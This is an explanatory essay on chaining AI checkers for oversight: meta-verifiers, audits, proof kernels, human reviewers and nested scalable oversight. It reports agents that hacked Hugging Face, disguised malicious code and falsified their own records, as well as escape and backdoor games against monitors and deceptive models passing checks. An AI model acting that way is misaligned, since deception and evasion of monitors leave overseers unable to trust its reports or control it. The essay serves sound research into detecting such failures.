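This reward depends only on the score, so a checker that gave a bad proof 0 because of an error it had made up would still get full marks. The researchers therefore had mathematicians grade the checker's analyses too, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. The meta-verifier judges whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. The researchers then multiplied the checker's original reward by the meta-verifier's grade.

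On proofs held back from training, the meta-verifier's average rating of the checker's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the checker's scores were no more accurate than before, so it hadn't become better at telling good proofs from bad ones. Because the checker had been trained to get high ratings from the meta-verifier, the increase alone is weak evidence that its analyses improved, just as a generator's rising acceptance rate is weak evidence that its output improved.

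The researchers later used the two models to label new proofs:

1. The checker analyses each proof several times.
2. For every analysis that reports a problem, the meta-verifier gives several opinions, and the majority decides whether the problem is real.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score survive this review, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis finds a real problem, the proof gets a 1. Researchers discard unclear cases or send them to experts.

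In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced all the human ones. Shao and colleagues say that the labels agreed well with expert judgement but give no figure. They argue, plausibly, that reviewing a reported problem is easier than finding one and that models learn to do it from fewer examples. But the meta-verifier only sees analyses that report a problem, so for a proof that gets a 1, the system depends on repeated checks by the same model, with all the limits shown in the table above.

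In the hardest tests, the system kept revising a proof until it passed 64 checks in a row or ran out of rounds. That would stop almost any flaw the model had a fair chance of detecting, but one it couldn't detect would get through every time. The best evidence that few such flaws remained comes from mathematicians who graded the final proofs. They judged that the system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and gave it 118 out of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90.

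*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) extends the idea with the hypothesis that criticising a critique is easier than criticising the original answer, and that each further level of critique is easier still. A person who couldn't judge a very capable model's answer might then be able to judge a critique of a critique of it. The researchers tested this with people reviewing people, people reviewing AI and AI reviewing itself, and report that the results support the hypothesis.

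If it holds generally, the regress becomes an advantage, since every further level makes the reviewer's task easier. There are two reasons for caution. First, a reviewer at the third level has more opinions to read than one at the first, so a fair test has to compare the chain with the same number of separate first-level critiques. Second, a critique can fail by leaving something out. If nobody at the first level noticed that a literature review omits the most important trial, later reviewers will discuss other things unless someone goes back to the original answer, which is no longer an easy task.

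In January 2026, Silva and colleagues reviewed work on models that judge other models' judgements, which they call meta-judging. In one study, models graded 350 judgements and discarded those with low grades, which raised precision by more than 15% on a standard test. In another, a single model answered questions, judged its own answers, judged those judgements, and trained on the results. Its win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4% on AlpacaEval 2, which itself uses a language model to decide the winner. But the model gave too many high scores, its gains levelled off by the third round, and it improved little at judging answers it hadn't written. A third study found that meta-judges were about as biased as a single judge, except that the order of the answers affected them somewhat less.

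Silva and colleagues call meta-judging promising but conclude that adding layers of model judges has limited value, because the models share biases and a meta-judge mostly tests whether a judgement is internally consistent, not whether it is true. The survey draws mainly on four studies, so this conclusion is more a considered opinion than a measured result. The criticism only partly applies to DeepSeek's system, because its meta-verifier learned from mathematicians' grades and because whether a proof contains a reported gap is a matter of fact. Few of the tasks in the survey have either advantage.

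### Measuring the checker

The third step of the regress argument assumes that every verdict needs its own check. But a firm can measure a checker's catch rate and keep rate once and apply them to all the checker's later verdicts. Rechecking a million verdicts takes a million more checks, while an audit to measure the two rates might need a thousand labelled outputs. That number doesn't grow with the volume of outputs, as long as the outputs stay similar and nobody trains the generator on the verdicts.

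The labels have to be much more accurate than the generator, though. If the labeller mislabels 2% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones, then in the running example, with 200 wrong answers in 1,000, it marks 196 of the wrong answers and 16 of the right ones as wrong. The checker rejects 60% of those 196 and 10% of those 16, so its catch rate appears to be 56% instead of 60%, which is close enough for most purposes.

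If only 20 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, the same labeller would mark about 40 as wrong, half of them mistakenly, and the catch rate would appear to be 35%. Audits therefore get harder as generators improve, and a labeller accurate enough to audit last year's model may not be accurate enough for this year's.

In practice, an audit can end when a further check couldn't change what anyone does. In the second case, if the labels are wrong only 0.1% of the time, the measured catch rate is 58%, about two points below the rate perfect labels would give. If the firm would make the same decision at either rate, it has no reason to pay for a check of the labels. But it has to know that the labels are that accurate, and it can't learn this from a model with the same blind spots as the checker.

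Yin (2026) gives the strictest version of this point in *Grading the Graders*, arguing that a chain of trust must never end with another language model's answer, because that answer is external to the model under test but not independent of it. This goes too far if it means a second model is worthless, because models share only some of their errors. But the rule is sensible for the last link in the chain, where nobody will catch what the model misses.

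Yin also describes how a checker can pass its audit and still fail in use. One mathematics checker gave the right verdict in all 42 of its test cases. The model it was supposed to check then broke a problem into the wrong parts and sent it only those parts, so the checker never received the final answer. Its verdicts on the parts could all have been right while the final answer was wrong. An audit therefore has to cover the whole arrangement, including who or what chooses the checker's input.

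### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what the three investigators found in six days on OpenAI's premises. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents sent each other.

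The three investigators couldn't read all this in the time they had, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, at a cost of about $400,000 in credits. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack had been running on the same model. The investigators warn that the model may have made errors they didn't catch, biased their impressions, or deceived them. They noticed no lying but write that they are "not confident we would have detected it if it occurred".

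They tested the analysis wherever they could find a question with a definite answer.

| Question | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do the transcripts cover nearly all the activity on the message board? | An analysis agent searched for the source of 100 random messages | It found the exact action for 93 and the probable source of 6 more |
| Are the reconstructed times of events right? | The investigators hid known times, about 139,000 in all, and estimated each from its neighbours | The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes |
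| Do those times match OpenAI's records? | OpenAI supplied the true times of 20 actions | Times read from the transcripts were right to within seconds, and estimated ones to within minutes |

These are good audits, and the investigators are open about the audits' weaknesses. The test with hidden times favours stretches where known times lie close together, and the worst estimate was about nine hours off. The investigators conclude from the message search that the agents in their transcripts account for "well over 95%" of the activity. The sample alone doesn't quite support that, since one failure in 100 is compatible with a true share of about 95%.

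An earlier search shows why such tests matter. An analysis agent searched a smaller set of transcripts and traced 3 of 15 messages about the attack to their writers. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and traced 6. The agent had missed at least half of the messages that could be traced, and nobody could have known this from its report.

Questions about motives and deception were much harder to test. In one case, an attacking agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that wrote up the case didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the plan. The second analysis was even further from what the investigators considered the plain reading. In The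 Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk calls the AI analysis "very credulous" and says that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it.

An early search for deception also missed that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. The investigators came across examples in follow-up work, searched specifically for falsified records, and found at least 96 cases. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages of reports, and this model output needed checking too. The investigators had no time to read and use much of the results from three of the twelve searches.

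All this makes the report's positive findings more trustworthy than its negative ones, because a person has been able to look at any message it quotes. Its finding that the searches turned up no successful attempt to alter a transcript after the fact depends on agents that are known to have missed things, and Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule such attempts out. They also think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors. But there wasn't enough time, and the realistic alternative was to know far less about the incident.

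Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Greenblatt had no strong reason to suspect the analysis agents of sabotage this time but doubts that future investigators will be able to say the same. Hall and Thompson list as an open question whether a model can faithfully audit another from the same company. Spot checks by people still help against a deceptive analyst, but a random sample of its claims won't reveal what it chose to leave out. To find those omissions, an investigator needs facts that the analyst didn't help produce, such as the 20 times that OpenAI supplied from its own records.

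## Where a chain of checkers can end

OpenAI's timestamps were useful to the investigators because no language model had produced them. They served as an *endpoint*, which is anything that ends a chain of checks without another model checking it. An endpoint can be wrong, but its mistakes must be rare enough for the purpose, and ideally they have different causes from the mistakes of the models it checks. Proof kernels, tests, labelled samples and people can all be endpoints, and each leaves something unchecked.

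### Proof kernels

In the late 1960s the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn designed Automath, a language for writing proofs that a computer could check. A proof system meets the *de Bruijn criterion*, named after him, if it writes out each proof in enough detail for a small, separate program, the kernel, to confirm it. Nobody then has to trust the source of the proof, whether it is a mathematician, a huge search program or a language model that guesses, because the kernel rejects any wrong step. The kernel of one such system, HOL Light, has only about 400 lines of code, so a person can read all of it.

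In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map, but their proof relied on computer calculations too long for anyone to check by hand. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof that the kernel of the proof assistant Coq accepts. A sceptic can now examine the kernel and the statement of the theorem instead of the calculations.

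A proof assistant's kernel catches nearly every invalid proof, however capable or deceptive the model that wrote it. It accepts every correct proof written out in full, but it rejects a sound argument with a gap that any mathematician could fill. It suits mathematics and programs whose requirements someone can state exactly, but it can't confirm, for example, that a literature review is complete.

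The kernel confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but the statement may not be the one the user wanted. Suppose a firm wants a sorting program with a proof that its output is in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the kernel will accept a proof that it does. The firm should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. Similar mistakes happen in mathematics. In the proof assistant Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook can change meaning. And if a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion can be proved from them.

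Yin points out that this weakness remains in Safe, a 2025 system that uses Lean to check each step of a model's mathematical reasoning. A language model also writes the formal statements, and the kernel can't check whether they match the original problem. Mistranslations may even be more common among proved statements than among all statements. Suppose a model translates 1,000 true claims, 50 of them wrongly, and the system proves 30% of the faithful statements but 60% of the faulty ones, because some of those are trivially true. It proves 285 faithful statements and 30 faulty ones, so 9.5% of the proved statements are mistranslations, compared with 5% of all statements.

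Someone therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it uses. The main practical benefit of a kernel is that this is usually far less work than reading the proof.

The kernel itself runs on other software. In "Reflections on Trusting Trust", his 1984 Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described an attack on the compiler, the program that turns readable source code into instructions for a machine:

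1. The attacker changes the compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program.
2. The attacker also makes it add both changes whenever it compiles a new version of the compiler.
3. After compiling the compiler once, the attacker deletes the changes from its source code.

If a compiler contains this attack, every later compiler built with it does too, but nobody can find the attack by reading the source code. So someone who has read all 400 lines of a kernel still doesn't know exactly what the machine will run.

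The regress recurs here in a mild form. People can check the same proof with kernels that different teams wrote in different languages, and a false proof would have to get past all of them. Kernels do have bugs. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues, who work on Coq, wrote in 2020 that people had found about one critical bug a year in it. An honest mistake in a proof is unlikely to hit such a bug. Training a generator on the kernel's results is riskier, because it would reinforce any proof that happened to exploit one.

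### Tests with a definite result

A program can often check part of a requirement even when nobody can state all of it formally. Running code shows what it does on the inputs tested. Looking up a citation shows whether the paper exists, but not whether it supports the sentence citing it. Measuring an outcome, such as whether a repaired machine works, shows what happened in that case, but sometimes too late to prevent damage.

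Fixed rules have practical advantages over a model. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) scored nine models' decisions about cancer treatment with fixed rules rather than a model as judge. Running the scoring again gives identical verdicts, and no model grades itself or a competitor. However, a fixed rule also repeats its mistakes, such as rejecting a right answer in wording the rule doesn't cover.

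A test also depends on its inputs. Yin cites a program that lets an agent act only if the platform's records show that someone authorised the action. In its evaluation, the program blocked every unauthorised action when the records were genuine, but 8.8% of attacks succeeded when 10% of the confirmation records were forged.

The most common gap is that a test examines only what the generator proposed. In one of Yin's experiments, a mathematics system answered a = 2 to a problem with two solutions, 0 and 2. The answer passed a check that substituted 2 into the problem, but substituting a proposed solution can't reveal a missing one. Yin then had a program solve the equation and compare all the solutions with the system's answer, which exposed the omission.

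Yin builds a scale of six levels on this difference:

| Level | Where the condition comes from | What a pass guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | a language model's own claim | nothing | a model says it has checked its answer |
| L1 | a fixed rule taken from the problem or code | the output satisfies the rule | a check of the answer's format |
| L2 | an independent fact, such as a known answer or a measurement | the proposed answer is correct | substituting a solution into an equation |
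| L3 | one property that a program can decide completely | nothing is missing, for that property | comparing complete sets of solutions |
| L4 | a proof system for a whole domain | the same, throughout the domain | the Rust compiler's check of memory use |
| L5 | any property whatever | impossible | none |

Nobody can build an L5 checker, partly because no program can decide a non-trivial question about the behaviour of every possible program (Rice's theorem), and partly because no formal system contains every fact about the world. Yin concludes that checks of diagnoses or factual claims can't rise above L2, except where someone has turned part of the question into a formal rule.

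According to Yin, a chain of trust can end in a proof kernel, a definition or an agreed standard. Units of measurement are the clearest case of an agreed standard. A laboratory checks its ruler against a more accurate one, and that one against a more accurate one still, but the chain ends at the metre itself because physicists define it by the speed of light.

In a medical example, Yin's program calculates the Alvarado score, a standard rule for suspected appendicitis, from eight items in a patient's record. If items are missing, it gives the range of possible scores. For one invented patient, the range was 3 to 8, too wide to support a language model's confident diagnosis. For another, it was 7 to 9, high enough to indicate a high risk whatever the missing value was. The chain ends with the patient's data and a rule that doctors have agreed to use, but neither establishes whether the patient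 actually has appendicitis.

The scale is useful as a set of questions to ask about a checker, but the evidence for it is thin. Yin, the paper's only author, tested few cases and used one family of models. On 20 mathematics problems, the system with checks got 16, 15 and 13 right in three runs, while the model alone got all 20 right each time. Yin acknowledges this and argues that the benefit is in reporting errors, but hasn't measured it. Yin also had language models sort checking methods into levels. They agreed well with each other but only moderately with Yin. No human raters have tried the scale, so its own test relies on language models.

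A checker's level also doesn't show how often it is wrong. Yin tested two filters from NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, both at L0 because a language model makes the decision. The input filter stopped two kinds of attack in all 30 runs of each, and the output filter stopped none. A firm choosing between them would need to measure their error rates.

### Auditing accepted outputs

A firm can measure the residual error directly by drawing a random sample of the outputs that the checker accepted and having someone label them. It doesn't need to know the catch rate or the keep rate. If a share e of accepted outputs is wrong, a sample of n contains no errors with probability

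(1 − e)ⁿ.

If the true error rate e is 0.0099, an audit of 300 items has a 5% chance of finding no errors. The chance is smaller at higher error rates, so a clean audit of 300 shows with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. For a clean sample of n items, this upper limit is approximately 3/n. The limit is higher if the audit finds errors.

| Errors found | Upper limit with 300 labels | Upper limit with 3,000 labels |
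|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.26% |

Lowering the limit to a tenth of its value takes ten times as many labels, and expert labels are slow to produce. In one medical dataset, doctors spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. At that speed, 300 labels take 145 hours and 3,000 take 1,450 hours.

The limit holds only for outputs like the ones in the sample. If 5% of next month's accepted answers concern a subject the audit never included, and half of those are wrong, the error rate will be at least 2.5%, whatever the audit found. Training the generator on the checker's verdicts also makes an earlier audit out of date.

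Repeating an audit until it succeeds also invalidates it. If the true error rate is 1%, one sample in 20 will contain no errors by chance, so a team that keeps drawing new samples has an even chance of getting a clean one within 14 attempts.

Labels can also be wrong. If the labeller notices only a share s of the errors, a clean audit of n outputs limits the true error rate only to about

3/(ns).

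A labeller who misses half the errors therefore doubles the limit from 1% to 2%. Missed errors matter more in audits than in ordinary labelling, because the checker has already accepted every wrong answer in the sample, and a person may find those answers convincing too.

### How far a judge can stretch the labels

Since labels are expensive, researchers have tried to combine a few of them with a model's verdicts on thousands of unlabelled outputs. The labelled outputs show how the judge errs, and a statistical correction then removes its bias from the larger set. If unlabelled outputs are plentiful, the share of labels that an estimate of the generator's accuracy still needs is about

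1 − ρ²,

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. In the running example, ρ is 0.5. The judge therefore saves a quarter of the labels, so 750 labels with its help are worth as much as 1,000 without it.

Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2025) that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can cut the number of labels by more than half. The savings in their experiments were even smaller. Developers usually face this limit when they test a new model that may be better than any available judge.

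A judge can also fail to save any human labels. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested judges whose scores were supposed to match workers' ratings. The scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings, so by the formula they could save at most 8.5% of the labels. In practice, estimates that used the judge were typically no more precise than estimates from the human labels alone. Individual workers' ratings vary a great deal, and no judge could predict all of that variation, so a judge may save more labels on questions with a definite answer.

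Corrections are riskier when a firm compares two generators. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that a correction suited to one model's outputs may not suit another's. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and lets them differ between groups of outputs, but someone still has to find out what those rates are.

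A firm can also use labels to estimate how far several judges share errors, which it can't learn from their agreement alone. The methods in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) need about 100 trusted labels for this. Random mistakes in the labels had little effect on the estimate, but systematic ones could distort it, according to the paper.

People can also write the correct answer to each question and give it to the judge. Michael Krumdick and colleagues tested this in *No Free Labels* (2025), using 1,200 model responses that people had marked as correct or incorrect. Judges did poorly on questions they couldn't answer themselves, even when their overall agreement with people looked high. The small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with people more often when given good human-written answers than the much stronger GPT-4o did when given model-written ones.

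A person writes each reference answer once, and the judge can then use it to grade any number of models. This works well for a fixed set of test questions but not for new questions from users.

### Whether the labels are right

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) collects solutions with known errors in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the invented language Lojban. Experts wrote, revised or reviewed the material. Most of the flawed solutions are annotated with the error's location or a description of it, so a tester can see whether a checker that rejects a solution has found the actual error.

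Many rejections don't pass this test. On graduate-level science questions, the best model Recchia and colleagues tested identified the first error in 69% of the flawed solutions. They also tested models on arguments about computer programs that reached the right conclusion for a wrong reason. The best model found the fault in 40% of these, and a human expert in 26%. A checker that rejects a bad answer for an invented reason is right by chance, and it may not catch other errors at the same rate. However, these figures also depend on a model's judgement, because a Claude model decided whether each explanation matched the expert's. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour certain styles of explanation.

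Two clinicians answered each of 319 medical questions. They could use the internet and see a GPT-4 model's answer, but not the official answer key. On 97 questions, neither clinician chose the official answer. The researchers left these questions out of their tests because they couldn't tell whether the clinicians or the key was wrong, or whether British-trained doctors follow different practices from those in the American exam. The 319 questions were unusually hard, because the researchers had chosen mostly ones that the model got wrong. Even so, an auditor who relied on the key alone would have had doubtful labels for 30% of the set.

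The programming problems caused much less disagreement. On 32 of about 650, the two programmers disagreed with each other or with the original label, and a computer science lecturer decided those cases. Two reviewers marked every sentence of the surgical material, and on 20% of the sentences one objected and the other did not. Anyone who doubts a programming label can run the program, while a doctor who doubts an answer about surgery has to consult books or colleagues.

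Labels must also be independent of the system under test. Some of the test cases for *VerifiQuant* (2026), a system for financial questions, came from the same rules that the system enforces, so good results on them might have meant little. Five people with financial training therefore labelled a separate set of questions without seeing each question's source or any system's answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues for fixed checks over model judges, but experts scored only 15 of its 54 code-quality cases, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with that model.

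### People who check a model that is usually right

Most chains of checks eventually reach a person, and people have biases of their own. The main experiment in *Confirmation bias* involved 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban. Every question had two possible answers. For each one, the participants went through the same steps:

1. They estimated how likely each answer was.
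2. They read an answer with reasoning from GPT-4, which they knew was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimate.
3. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI, and gave a final estimate.

Half of the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to test its answer.

GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. The participants were right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accepting every answer unread would therefore have worked at least as well as having people spend 20 minutes on each, which cost $17.50 per question.

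On average, researching GPT-4's answer made participants more confident in it even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose more when it was right. One possible reason, based on their written comments, is that many took the absence of contradicting evidence as support. One wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Someone who looks up the claims in a mostly accurate explanation will find that most are true and may never reach the false one. GPT-4's suggested questions didn't reliably direct people to it. For the wrong answers, experts thought only 39% of the suggestions would help a non-expert find the truth. Confidence followed the same pattern among later participants, who could earn $15 for each correct answer.

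An earlier experiment with 192 people, described in the longer version of *Confirmation bias*, can be used to estimate how well people checked a model's answers. Each person discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, whose initial answer was right for exactly three of them. In the 192 cases where it was wrong, people reached the right answer 72 times, a catch rate of 37.5%. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies a keep rate of about 82% in the cases where the initial answer was right. The catch rate overstates people's skill as checkers, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model switched to arguing for the right answer. People got the right answer by exposing contradictions or piecing together information from the model in only 40 of the 72.

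Half of the participants in that experiment first read the model's arguments for both answers. They didn't do significantly better than the others overall, but they did better when the model was wrong. This second result is promising for methods in which models argue opposite sides, though the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

A 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues had been more encouraging, with people and a model together doing better than either alone. *Confirmation bias* reanalyses its data and finds that on factual questions, people who ended up right had exchanged fewer messages with the model than people who ended up wrong (4.5 against 5.6 on average). Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest, which works only while people know things the model doesn't. The message counts are weak evidence for this explanation,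 since people would ask more about questions they find difficult anyway.

These experiments used non-experts and models from 2023, and common sense was little help with the specialised questions. Experts would probably do better. But current models make fewer mistakes, and if those mistakes are also less obvious, ordinary users may now catch an even smaller share of them.

### When the person is the weakest checker

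A weak checker does the most damage at the end of a chain, where it can overrule everything before it. Suppose a system has answered 1,000 two-option questions and got only ten wrong. A person who catches 37.5% of wrong answers and keeps 82% of right ones then gives the final answers. The person corrects about four of the ten errors but changes about 178 right answers to wrong ones, so the error rate rises from 1% to 18%. If the person can only send answers back for more work, the error rate among approved answers falls slightly, to about 0.8%, but the person also sends back about 178 right answers.

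A person who knew that the system was right 99% of the time would probably overrule it less often, which would protect the right answers but leave more of the errors. *FindTheFlaws* offers a hint that such expectations matter. One clinician agreed with the model on 69% of the first 149 questions, although the model was right on about 20% of them according to the answer key. After the researchers warned the clinicians about this, that clinician agreed with the model on 58% of the remaining questions, and the clinician's agreement with the key rose from 46% to 58%. The nine others, who shared the second set of reviews, hardly changed. The evidence is limited because the change came from one person, who answered different questions before and after the warning.

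A safer arrangement is for people to answer before they see the model's answer. Ten people in *Confirmation bias* researched the main set of questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. They were right 73% of the time, about as often as the others, but their results varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that working alone helps. But a firm could test its reviewers on questions with known answers and use the best ones for its audits.

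Firms also ask people for approval when they need someone to take responsibility, and approval is easily confused with a check. Yin distinguishes records that someone authorised an action from evidence that the action was right and from evidence that it took place. A click on "approve" records authorisation, but it was poor evidence of safety in Anthropic's test of Claude Code, where people approved most of the dangerous commands.

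Only people can settle some questions, because the answers depend on what people want or have agreed. These include which properties a sorting program must have, how much harm an error does, and what counts as correct. Even experts may disagree. One of the two Lojban reviewers in *FindTheFlaws* objected to 18 questions because both possible answers broke a rule of sentence construction. The other reviewer, who had chaired the committee that defines the language, replied that Lojban speakers disagree about whether breaking such a rule makes a sentence ungrammatical. Another checker couldn't have settled this, because the speakers themselves hadn't agreed.

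## Chains in which each checked model becomes the next checker

People can audit a model's work only while they can still tell good work from bad. For models beyond that point, some researchers propose a chain of checks. Developers start with a weak model that they have tested thoroughly and trust, and use it to check a slightly stronger one. If the stronger model passes, they trust it too and use it to check one that is stronger still. Trust in every model in the chain therefore depends on human testing or some other endpoint at the start. Each step in the chain brings in a new and more capable model, whereas in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, successive critics discuss the same answer.

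The idea grew out of two proposals from 2018. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, by Leike, Krueger and colleagues, proposed *recursive reward modelling*, in which a user trains a first agent by rating its results, and that agent then helps the user rate the results of a more capable one. For example, an agent that summarises plots and checks grammar could help someone judge a novel written by another agent. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, by Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, proposed *iterated amplification*. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the model then learns to give the combined answer by itself. With the improved model, the person can take on harder questions. The method worked on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. But a hand-written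 program took the person's place, so the experiments don't show whether people can split up real questions.

Leike and colleagues compared their ladder to a proof by induction. If the first agent is sound, and each sound agent leads to a sound successor, then every agent is sound. They left open whether small mistakes at one step would cause larger ones at the next. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of amplification in which a person working with the model inspects it each time its training target changes.

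### Oversight as a game with Elo ratings

Engels and colleagues call this kind of chain *nested scalable oversight*, and in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* they tried to calculate how often it would work. They wanted a failure rate they could compare with safety limits in other industries, such as the American limit for nuclear reactors of a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year.

They treat each check as a game between an overseer and a stronger model that tries to get past it. Both players have Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer's rating is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

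P = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a player with a 400-point lead wins 91% of the time.

A model also has a general rating, for which the researchers used its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They assume that a model's skill at a particular game depends on its general ability in three phases. Below some minimum, the model can't really play, and a little more ability makes no difference. Above the minimum, its rating for the game rises linearly with its general rating. Once it plays as well as possible, like a perfect player of noughts and crosses, further ability adds nothing. The researchers tested this on a simple counting game and found roughly these three phases, with some deviations among the weaker models.

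Overseers and their opponents have separate lines, because skill at catching deception may grow faster or slower than skill at deceiving. To model a ladder, the researchers divide the gap in general ability into n equal steps. The trusted model plays an opponent one step above it, then a model at that higher level acts as overseer for the next step, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product

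P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ.

### When an extra step helps

Suppose that the gap in general ability is 400 points, that each point of general ability adds one point of skill on either side, and that the task favours neither side when the players are equally able. With a single step, the overseer is 400 points behind and wins 9.1% of the time. With two steps, each overseer is 200 points behind and wins 24% of the time, but both have to win, which happens 5.8% of the time.

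Now suppose the task gives the overseer a 400-point advantage at equal ability. A single step is then an even match, but with two steps each overseer has a 200-point lead.

| | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task favours neither side: each step | 9.1% | 24.0% | 31.7% |
| Task favours neither side: whole ladder | 9.1% | 5.8% | 3.2% |
| Task favours the overseer by 400 points: each step | 50% | 76.0% | 82.3% |
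| Task favours the overseer by 400 points: whole ladder | 50% | 57.7% | 55.7% |

Smaller steps make each game easier for the overseer but add games that must be won. The overseer is always the weaker player, so when the task favours neither side, its chance of winning each game stays below one half however small the step. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best in that case. Extra steps help only when the task favours the overseer, and only up to a certain number.

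The size of that advantage matters more than the number of steps. With the same 400-point advantage, crossing a 1,600-point gap takes eight steps, and the whole ladder succeeds about 11% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a single leap. If the advantage were 1,200 points, the same eight steps would succeed 97.5% of the time.

### Estimates from four games

To measure the advantage in practice, the researchers had up to 14 language models play four games against each other. In Mafia, a group of villagers tries to identify the killer among them. In Debate, a judge chooses between two models that argue for opposite answers. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and another looks for it. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates the outcome. The success rates below are for a gap of 400 points in general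 ability, using the best number of steps.

| Game | What greater general ability does | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | improves the judge but not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia | improves both sides, the villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | improves both sides, the attacker faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | improves the monitor but hardly the escaping AI | 9.4% |

The much better figure for Debate is not directly comparable with the others, because a judge who guesses is right 50% of the time, while an overseer who plays the other games at random almost never wins.

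These are projections, because every game the models played had only one step. The models' general ratings spanned 274 points, so a 400-point gap lies beyond anything the researchers measured. This matters most for Backdoor Code, where even the strongest attackers did not clearly win more than half the time against the weakest overseers. The estimate of 10% assumes that attackers keep improving at the same rate. But stronger attackers improved because more of their backdoors worked, not because they hid them better, and that kind of improvement has to stop once nearly all of them work. The estimate may therefore be too pessimistic.

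Engels and colleagues list further limits. Multiplying the chances assumes that the steps are independent, but real dependencies could make errors compound or cancel. Models of similar design share errors, for instance, so a flaw that one overseer can't detect may escape the next one too. The deceptive models were told to deceive, and a model trained to deceive might behave differently. Chatbot Arena ratings are only a rough measure of general ability. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones, though the formula doesn't depend on them.

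The paper also covers the case where developers repeat the whole climb at regular intervals. If each climb has a 10% chance of failing, and a single failure means losing control for good, the chance of losing control within seven climbs is better than even.

### Whether a model that passed a check can be trusted to check

In these games, the overseer wins by stopping a hostile model. But developers need a stronger model they can trust as the next checker, and catching a hostile one doesn't provide that. A passed check doesn't guarantee it either. A model may answer every test question honestly and still lack the skill to recognise a dishonest successor. Worse, it may have passed by hiding its aims, in which case developers will have made a good deceiver the next checker.

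Current checks let bad models through. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, notes that standard tests recently failed to distinguish models in commercial use from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, meaning to pursue aims their developers don't want. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment as severe as the incidents showed. It has since added tests for that behaviour. A post from Redwood Research expressed uncertainty about whether current techniques alone would reliably catch a misaligned frontier model about a year later.

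The damage one bad model does depends on how it behaves as a checker. Suppose that 20% of the candidates for each rung are untrustworthy, and that a trustworthy checker has the keep rate of 0.9 and catch rate of 0.6 from the running example. Then 10% of the models it accepts are untrustworthy. An untrustworthy checker might be careless and accept every candidate, or partisan and reject candidates until an untrustworthy one comes along.

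| Rungs climbed | Newest model is untrustworthy, if bad checkers are careless | Newest model is untrustworthy, if bad checkers are partisan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 11% | 19% |
| 5 | 11.1% | 41% |
| 10 | 11.1% | 65% |

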